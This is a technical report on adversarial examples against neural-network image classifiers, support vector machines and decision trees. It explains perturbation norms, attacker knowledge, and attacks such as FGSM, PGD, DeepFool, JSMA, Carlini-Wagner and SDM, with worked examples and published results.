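# Adversarial samples against image classifiers, support vector machines and decision trees

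## What is an adversarial sample, and what does an attacker need to know?

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. The alteration is usually slight enough that a photograph still looks the same to a person, or a malicious file still runs. Researchers often call such an input an "adversarial example". Security researchers call the attack evasion because the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data.

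The models in this report are classifiers, which take an input *x* (a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or word counts) and return one label *f*(*x*) from a fixed set. The adversarial sample is *x* + δ, where the perturbation δ is the change made to *x*.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image that a network would get wrong. Their attacker picks a wrong label *l* and solves

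minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *l* and every pixel of *x* + δ lying between 0 and 1,

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation. The smallest such length over all the wrong labels is the minimum adversarial distance of *x*. The other common formulation fixes the size of the change in advance and goes for the most damage within it. In the notation of the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), lightly simplified, that is

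maximise L(*x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in Δ,

where *y* is the correct label, L is the loss (the measure of error that training drives down) and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, normally all those no larger than a budget ε.

Which version to use depends on what one wants to learn. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, observed that a defender can stop a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold, so an attacker who can make larger changes should push well past it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, went further and called the idea that adversarial samples should be minimal the main misconception about evasion attacks. They argue that minimal perturbations measure a model's sensitivity, whereas judging its security requires increasing the allowed perturbation step by step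 and plotting how accuracy falls. By contrast, the definition in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires an adversarial sample to resemble a valid input. For malware, Biggio and Roli seem clearly right, since an attacker needs a malicious file to work but has no reason to keep it looking like the original. For images, some limit on the changes is hard to avoid, because a model that answers "7" is correct if the attacker has redrawn a 3 into a 7.

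An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats untargeted attacks as weaker, because anyone who can run a targeted attack can run it once for each wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input. Biggio and Roli call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted attacks "error-generic", because older work had already used "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or set of samples.

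### Measuring the change

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. Four norms are common: L0 counts the features that changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞ is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table compares a faint change to all 784 pixels of one image with a drastic change to eight of them.

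| Change to the image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changed by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Eight pixels switched from black to white | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2, though one is a faint grey layer over the whole image and the other is eight white specks. A budget can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is known. In their experiment on digits, Biggio and colleagues capped the L1 norm at 5000/255, or about 19.6. The specks fit under that cap, but the grey layer's L1 norm is about four times the cap. Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is L2 divided by the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 28 here, so the figure for the grey layer would be 0.1.

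Researchers use these norms as a rough stand-in for whether a person would notice a change. Carlini and Wagner concede that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". If a digit shifts one pixel to the side, nobody would care, but pixels all along its edges change by a large amount and every norm increases sharply. The eight specks have a tiny L0, but anyone can see them.

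A perturbation's effect on a model depends on its direction, not just its size, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. On a small digit network, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 that reduced accuracy to zero. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, the digits became hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

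Outside of images, changes are often judged by how much they hurt the attacker rather than by whether a person would notice them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave each feature of a spam message a weight and added up the weighted changes, a version of L1. Deleting the product's name would hurt the spammer more than deleting most other words, so it would have a larger weight. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add content, because removing an embedded object can corrupt the file.

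### How the three kinds of model reach a label

A neural network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest number. All these operations have derivatives (except at isolated kinks), so the chain rule, applied backwards layer by layer, gives the rate at which any class score changes with any pixel. The list of these rates is the input gradient. An attacker uses the same calculation as training, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image instead of the weights.

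A support vector machine (SVM) in its basic form separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of a score:

g(*x*) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + b.

Here the *x*ᵢ are training points, the yᵢ their labels, the αᵢ weights fixed in training, b an offset, and k, the kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. Training points similar to *x* push the score towards their own label. If k is the dot product, the score becomes w·*x* + b, with one fixed weight per feature, and the gradient is w at every input. A popular nonlinear alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. Its gradient is −2γ k(*x*, *x*ᵢ)(*x* − *x*ᵢ), a vector pointing from *x* towards the training point *x*ᵢ. The gradient of the full score is a weighted sum of these vectors, towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones, and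 nearby examples usually contribute most. An attacker can compute it directly, without working layer by layer, if the kernel has a derivative. For more than two classes, a common approach is to train one SVM per class and choose the label with the highest score.

Whether an SVM counts as differentiable depends on the output in question. Its label is a step function, flat everywhere except where it jumps, and has no useful derivative, but the score behind the label does have one. The same is true of a neural network. This is why *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists the SVM among non-differentiable models, while Biggio and colleagues publish its gradient. Papernot and colleagues themselves attack a linear SVM by moving the input along w, the gradient of its score.

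A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests. The root compares one feature with a fixed number, for example by testing whether pixel 350 is brighter than 0.5. The result determines the next test, until the input reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. If pixel 350 has the value 0.3, raising it to 0.4 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.51 sends the input down another branch, perhaps to another label. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same output, so the gradient is zero within a leaf and undefined at the thresholds. The same is true if the tree outputs a score instead of a label, because each leaf stores a constant score. An ensemble sums the outputs of many trees or takes a vote, so its output is also constant within regions, though the regions are smaller. Without a useful gradient, an attacker has to search through leaves or, as Biggio and Roli suggest,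 build a smooth surrogate and attack that. A tree is still not safe, because the nearest leaf with a different class may be only one threshold away.

### What the attacker knows

Everything above assumes an attacker who can inspect the model. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four mounts a white-box attack. Researchers deliberately assume this much knowledge to test the worst case. A model that fails this test may still withstand an attacker who knows less.

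An attacker who can only send inputs to the model may get back its scores. For a network or an SVM, a small change in the input changes the score slightly, so the attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by trying small changes. If the model returns only labels, most queries show no change, and the attacker learns something only near a decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues worked under this restriction when they attacked a commercial service run by Amazon, ignoring the confidence values it offered to keep the threat realistic. With labels alone, the three kinds of model look largely the same to the attacker.

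Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who has no access to the model but can collect new data from the same source as the training set. The attacker trains a surrogate model on this data and crafts adversarial samples against the surrogate, hoping they also fool the target. If the attacker can also get labels from the target, Biggio and colleagues recommend training the surrogate on those instead of the true labels, because the surrogate should copy the target's mistakes too.

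Attackers without access to a model's internals still need some knowledge, as Biggio and Roli point out, although people often describe such attacks as needing none. Someone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and can guess from the task what sort of pictures were used in training. If the attacker is wrong about the features, the attack fails. For example, adding code that never executes has no effect on a malware detector whose features come from the program's behaviour as it runs.

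### From spam filters to image classifiers

Research on adversarial samples began with spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated it as a game between a classifier and a spammer who knows everything about the classifier. The filter was naive Bayes, which scores each feature of a message by how strongly it indicates spam and adds up the scores. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the filter's threshold, called the "minimum cost camouflage", and makes those changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. This is already the minimum-distance attack, with distance measured in money instead of Euclidean length. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case, but the paper gives a dynamic-programming method that can get arbitrarily close.

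A year later Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can only submit more messages and see whether each is blocked. The attacker's goal is to find a low-cost message that gets through, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter. For linear classifiers with continuous features, they proved that the attacker can get within any chosen margin of the lowest possible cost with a manageable number of queries (polynomial in the size of the problem), and can do so by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. For features that are either present or absent and all cost the same to change, they proved that the attacker can find a message with at most twice the lowest possible cost.

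These results concerned linear or nearly linear models, and some researchers hoped that classifiers with curved decision boundaries would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported evading an SVM with an RBF kernel on only 0.025% of malicious PDFs, and credited the kernel for the low rate. But the attack they used was suited to linear classifiers. Later that year, Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, evaded SVMs and small neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score.

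Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness by chance in the same year. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter an image's label, expecting it to appear in the background or in the shape of the object. The changes they found, using a general-purpose optimiser, were almost invisible. Against AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures they published as "ostrich".

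Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial samples, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, though many readers took the problem for a defect of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported evidence of this in the original paper. On MNIST, they needed an average distortion of 0.058 to bring a network with two hidden layers down to zero accuracy, and 0.062 to do the same to a plain linear classifier.

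## How are adversarial images crafted against neural networks?

The quickest attack on a neural network treats it as a linear classifier. Suppose a linear model gives an image x the score w·x + b. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, which is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all pixels. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best perturbation is therefore ε sign(w), which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

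Suppose a linear model assigns each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST-sized image a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. If the attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each change adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, for a total of 3.92. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its typical size is 0.005 × √784, or 0.14. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.1, but the one that follows the weights has 28 times the effect. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it is larger for a photograph with more pixels.

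### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A network's loss L is not linear in the pixels, but close to a given image it is roughly so: L(*x* + δ, *y*) ≈ L(*x*, *y*) + δ·∇L, where ∇L is the input gradient. The same argument then applies with the gradient in place of the weights, and the altered image is

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇L(*x*, *y*)).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes one gradient, moves every pixel up or down by ε, and clips any value outside the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

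Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most. This is correct under an L∞ limit, because changing a pixel with a small gradient still helps a little and doesn't reduce how much the other pixels can change. An L2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the exact perturbation that does the most damage within the budget. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained such a model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. On all ten digits at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence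 of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and would be obvious in a photograph. The researchers defend it on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty.

The change can be far smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. The paper's example uses GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time, and an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph of a panda looks the same as the original, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon.

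According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM on ImageNet, with ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels out of 255. Increasing ε sixteenfold therefore changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. At large ε, FGSM seems to be limited by the direction of its step, which depends entirely on the gradient at the original image.

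### Several steps: projected gradient descent

A made-up model with two features shows how a single step can go wrong. Let m be the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class over its rival, with

m = 1.5 − x₁ + x₂ − 3·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.1).

The label flips when m is negative. The original input is (0, 0), where m is 1.5, and the attacker may move each feature by up to 0.3 in either direction.

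At (0, 0) the expression 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 is negative, so the last term is zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient of m is (−1, 1), so an attacker trying to lower m raises x₁ and lowers x₂. One full sign step leads to (0.3, −0.3), where m is still 0.3, so the attack fails.

The attacker can instead take two steps of 0.15 and recompute the gradient in between. The first step leads to (0.15, −0.15), where m is 1.05. There 2x₁ + x₂ is 0.15, so the point is past the kink and the last term now affects m. The gradient is (−7, −2), so the attacker should now raise both features. The second step leads to (0.3, 0), where m is −0.3 and the label flips. The full step failed because it lowered x₂, which reduces the margin only on the near side of the kink. The gradient at the starting point doesn't show how the margin changes on the other side. Many networks contain thousands of such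 kinks, one for each unit that sets negative numbers to zero.

If the attacker continues, a third step would take x₁ to 0.45, which is over the budget. The attacker sets x₁ back to 0.3 and keeps the change to x₂, arriving at (0.3, 0.15), where m is −0.6. A fourth step reaches (0.3, 0.3), where m is −0.9, the lowest value within the budget.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this procedure the standard white-box attack under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated sign steps. For an L∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

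1. Choose a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label.
2. Start from a random point within the budget by shifting each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: reset any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Clip it to the valid brightness range as well.
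5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times. If time allows, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

Each round computes *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α sign(∇L(*x*ₜ, *y*))), where Π is the projection. The random start makes the attack depend less on the gradient at the original image. In the two-feature example, a start at (0.1, 0.1) is past the kink, so the first gradient has the correct sign for both features.

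The extra steps matter most against a hardened network. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could lower it only slightly further. They therefore also attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on PGD samples crafted during the training itself. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 and steps of 2, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

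| Attack on the hardened network | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would overstate its accuracy under attack by ten percentage points. The stronger test, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, requires computing 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM requires one.

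Mądry and colleagues also tested whether another attack could do much better than PGD. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with nearly the same final loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. However, they measured cross-entropy loss, which does not perfectly track the attacker's goal of getting a wrong label. The result also gives no assurance when the gradient is useless to an attacker, a condition called gradient masking.

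### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which is harder because the label has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(*x* + δ, *l*), with every pixel between 0 and 1,

where the loss is small when the network favours the wrong label *l*. The constant c sets how much distance counts against success. If c is too large, the best solution is to stay near the original image and the label does not change. If it is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is bigger than it needs to be. The attacker therefore solves the problem again and again with different values of c and keeps the closest image that succeeds.

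The L-BFGS attack is named after the optimiser it uses. The optimiser uses the last few gradients to estimate how the objective curves, which helps it choose better steps than the gradient alone would suggest. The attack would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but a network's loss has many dips, so the result is an approximation. The attack suits the L2 norm and can target any chosen label, but it is slow because every value of c needs a full optimisation.

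#### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoided the search over c. For a linear model with two classes, in which the sign of the score decides the label, there is a formula for the smallest perturbation. The nearest point on the decision boundary lies straight along the weight vector, at a distance of |score| / ‖w‖₂, and the perturbation that reaches it is

δ = −score × w / ‖w‖₂².

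In the example with 784 weights, ‖w‖₂ is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, so the smallest L2 change that cancels a score of 2 is about 1.43, or 0.051 per pixel.

DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary. The attacker estimates the distance to each one by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients, then moves toward the nearest. Because the steps often end on the boundary itself, the DeepFool paper lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. The paper reports that the method usually needs fewer than three rounds.

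The perturbation DeepFool finds is not guaranteed to be the smallest, and the two-feature model above shows why. At (0, 0) the margin is 1.5 and its gradient is (−1, 1), so the formula moves the input to (0.75, −0.75), an L2 distance of 1.06. The margin there is −1.95, so the label has flipped and DeepFool stops. But the nearest point on the true boundary is about (0.24, 0.07), only 0.25 from the starting point. The example is contrived, with a sharp kink right beside the starting point, but the error has the same cause as FGSM's, which is using a gradient outside the region where it is accurate.

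DeepFool did well on real networks. The table gives some measurements from the DeepFool paper. Each entry is the L2 length of the average perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 length, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
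| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | – | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

DeepFool matches or slightly beats L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The DeepFool paper's comparison with FGSM favours DeepFool in two ways. First, it used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so FGSM changed the easy images more than necessary. (Requiring 100% was impossible because on some datasets FGSM failed on some images at any ε.) Second, it measured the perturbations in L2, although FGSM limits the change in L∞. DeepFool has an L∞ version, which takes a sign step like FGSM's but calculates how long the step has to be. Measured in L∞, DeepFool's advantage over FGSM on the first two networks shrinks from about fivefold to about threefold. DeepFool is untargeted, so it doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular label.

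#### Changing only a few pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which aims to change as few pixels as possible (minimizing the L0 norm) but changes them by as much as the image format allows. The attack starts by computing the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. It uses this table to find pixels that, when made brighter, raise the target class's score and lower the sum of the other scores.

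Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pixels in pairs. For each pair, it adds up the two derivatives of the target score to get α, and all the derivatives of the other scores to get β. It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those where α is positive and β is negative. In the paper's example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target score and a total of 0.1 for the other scores, while a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9. The attacker turns both pixels fully white, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats the process until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

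Papernot and colleagues set that limit at 14.5% of the pixels and tried to turn each of 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits, making 270,000 attempts in all. They succeeded in 97.1% of them, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels in each successful sample. Digits were hardest to turn into a 1, as one might expect, because the attack could only add ink. A version that could only remove ink succeeded 64.7% of the time.

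White specks on a black background are easy to see, but people could still read most of the altered digits. Participants recruited online correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those in which the attack had changed fewer than about 14% of the pixels, and 71% of those with more pixels changed. Most of these samples therefore meet the requirement that a person can still read the original digit, but not the stricter requirement that a person notices no change.

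The attack took less than a second per digit, but the computation it needs rises steeply with image size. At every round, it must score about 307,000 pairs of pixels for a digit. An input for Inception v3, a common ImageNet classifier, is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which makes about 36 billion pairs.

#### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and improved each part of it. Their L2 attack minimises

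‖δ‖₂² + c·h(*x* + δ),

where h replaces the loss. Here c multiplies the term for success instead of the term for distance, so a larger c now pushes harder for the wrong label. They compared seven candidates for h and found that the most effective used the class scores before the softmax, Zᵢ:

h = max(highest Zᵢ among the other classes − Zₜ, −κ).

While another class leads the target class t, h is positive and the optimiser reduces the gap. Once the target leads by κ, h stops changing, and the only way to improve the objective is to bring the image closer to the original. Cross-entropy loss lacks this property because it keeps falling as confidence in the target increases. With κ = 0, the result lies just across the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes the sample well past it, as Biggio and colleagues recommended.

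Working with the scores also helps where the softmax saturates. If one class's score is 20 higher than another's, the lower-scoring class gets a probability of about two in a billion. Small changes to the pixels hardly change that probability but still change the scores. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits the use of scores with the attack's success against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Papernot and colleagues had computed JSMA's derivatives before the softmax for a similar reason.

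The attacker also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner did this with a change of variables, writing each pixel of the altered image as

*x* + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimising over w, which here is a new variable for each pixel and has nothing to do with a model's weights. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel, and the attacker can use a fast general-purpose optimiser such as Adam that knows nothing about limits.

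The attacker finds the constant c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one. Each value requires a complete optimisation, so the attack takes a lot of computation, as L-BFGS does.

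The other norms need adjustments, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) summarises. The L∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so ordinary gradient descent makes poor progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ, and lowered τ until the attack failed. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixels that contributed least, until too few remained to change the label.

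### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ, within a fixed budget, that changes the label of most images when the attacker adds it to them. Linear models show that such patterns can exist. The best L∞ perturbation against the classifier of 3s and 7s is ε times the signs of its weights, which are the same for every image, so one pattern works for all the 3s and its negative for all the 7s. In a network the gradient differs from image to image, so the attacker has to look for a δ that works on most of them. One way is to add up the loss over a large batch of images and run PGD on one shared δ. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes another way, which is to train a second network to turn random noise into a universal perturbation.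 The attacker does this heavy computation only once. After that, attacking a new image takes one addition and no access to the model, which helps when there is no time to compute a gradient, for instance on live video.

### Newer losses and step rules

Later white-box attacks mostly keep PGD's loop and change either the step size or the loss. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adjusts the step size during the attack, so the user no longer has to choose one. APGD is part of AutoAttack, a widely used test suite.

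In the preprint *SDM* (Sequential Difference Maximization), Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize the cross-entropy loss because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. In their example, one altered image leaves the correct label with a probability of 30% and the runner-up with 20%, while another leaves the correct label with 35% and a wrong label with 57%. PGD would favor the first because its loss is higher, 1.196 against 1.057, but only the second fools the network. For a hardened CIFAR-10 network, they found 190 images on which PGD failed and a Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded, and the failed attempts had the higher loss on average. This weakens the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, since PGD may well find nearly the highest loss available and still miss an adversarial sample.

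SDM therefore aims at the difference Pτ − P*y*, where P*y* is the probability of the correct label and Pτ the highest probability of any wrong one. The authors argue that maximising this difference directly tends to get stuck, so they split the work into stages, each beginning where the last one ended. The first stage only lowers P*y*. Later stages use a ratio which, as long as the attack is failing, comes to

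(Pτ − P*y*) / (Pτ − Pₙ),

where Pₙ is the *n*-th largest probability. The numerator is negative, so the ratio rises either when the leading wrong label catches up with the correct one or when Pₙ falls. Pushing down one minor label after another leaves more probability for the leading wrong label. The update itself is still PGD's sign step and projection. In the main experiments, 500 steps consist of four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage.

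Liu and colleagues tested SDM on two network designs, three image collections and four forms of adversarial training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Averaged over the four defences, SDM's success rate was 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points above PGD's and 3.9 to 4.6 points above APGD's. Its lead over a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to the same budget was much smaller, between 1.4 and 2.6 points. Much of the gain over PGD seems to come from comparing the correct label with the highest-scoring wrong label, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2016. Under an L2 budget, SDM led APGD by about 5 points, and the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack did badly.

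The size of the gain also depends on the defence. Against one of the two designs, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues, PGD succeeded on 56.6% of images, its Carlini-Wagner version on 56.3% and SDM on 58.8%. Mądry and colleagues had also found that using the Carlini-Wagner loss did not strengthen their attack. Against MART, a later variant of adversarial training, the three attacks succeeded on 48.5%, 53.7% and 54.4% of images, respectively. Testing with PGD alone would have overestimated MART's robustness by about six percentage points.

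In Liu and colleagues' results, APGD slightly outperforms SDM on CIFAR-10 at L∞ budgets of 16/255 and above, for example by 92.9% to 92.6%, although they write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget they tried. The difference matters little because nearly every attack succeeds at budgets that large. SDM's clearest practical advantage is that it works well with few steps. It led at every number of steps tested from 10 to 1,000, whereas APGD needed about 500 steps before its results settled. However, SDM's user has to divide the steps among cycles and stages. Liu and colleagues rely on trial and error to choose this division, so a new kind of network may need a different one.

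Other recent work tailors the attack to one architecture. *Feature Squeezing* ranked the Carlini-Wagner attacks above all earlier methods, but they succeed much less often against networks with a "tropical" layer, which replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) examines how the geometry of that layer interferes with the gradient and proposes a version of the attack for networks that use it.

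## How are support vector machines attacked?

For a linear SVM, a formula directly gives the smallest adversarial perturbation. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel generally has no such formula, so attackers usually follow the gradient of its score, as they would with a neural network. This works well with a wide kernel, but with a narrow one the gradient often points in the wrong direction, and the failed attacks can make the model look more robust than it is.

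### The exact attack on a linear SVM

A perturbation δ changes the score g(*x*) = w·*x* + b by w·δ, so the attacker reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −g(*x*). Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ (dual norm of w) × (norm of δ).

The minimum adversarial distance is |g(*x*)| divided by the dual norm of w. Some perturbation of exactly this size reaches the boundary, and no smaller one does. The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's duals.

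Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and *x* = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Altered point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 norm, 5 | 12/5 = 2.4 | (1.56, 0.08) |
| L∞ | L1 norm, 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (1.29, 0.29) |
| L1 | L∞ norm, 4 | 12/4 = 3 | (3, −1) |

The L2 attack moves the sample along w, using the same formula as DeepFool. The L∞ attack changes both features by the same amount, as FGSM does. The L1 attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does.

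All three points lie exactly on the boundary, so the attacker has to move slightly further to flip the label. Moving twice the distance gives a score of −12, which is as far from the boundary as the original but on the other side.

The formula assumes that features can take any value. If they cannot be negative, the attacker cannot use the point (3, −1). The attacker instead lowers the second feature to 0, which reduces the score to 4, and then removes the rest of the score by lowering the first feature. The result is (1.67, 0), with an L1 change of 3.33 instead of 3.

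SVM training is already designed to make the L2 distance large. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that it finds the boundary with the widest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest training points, while tolerating some violations. Points on the edge of the margin have a score of 1 or −1, so they are 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The widest margin possible for the data may still be narrow.

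Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, attacked linear SVMs trained on three pairs of MNIST digits and succeeded every time. The average L1 change was between 18 and 40, or about 0.02 to 0.05 per pixel. A larger C, which penalises margin violations more heavily during training, reduced the change needed in every case.

### More than two classes

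When an SVM has a separate weight vector wₖ for each class, Papernot and colleagues attack it in a single step,

*x*′ = *x* − ε wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂,

where k is the correct class and ε is the L2 length of the step. On MNIST, they set ε to 1.5 to get nearly all of 10,000 digits misclassified by the SVM under attack. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.054 per pixel, close to the 0.062 that Szegedy and colleagues reported for a linear classifier.

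The paper describes this step as orthogonal to the weight vector, which contradicts its formula. The formula is correct. The step runs along the weight vector and is orthogonal to the decision boundary, as the paper says one sentence earlier. A step orthogonal to *w* would not change the score. In the example above, adding (4, −3) to *x* changes the score by 12 − 12 = 0.

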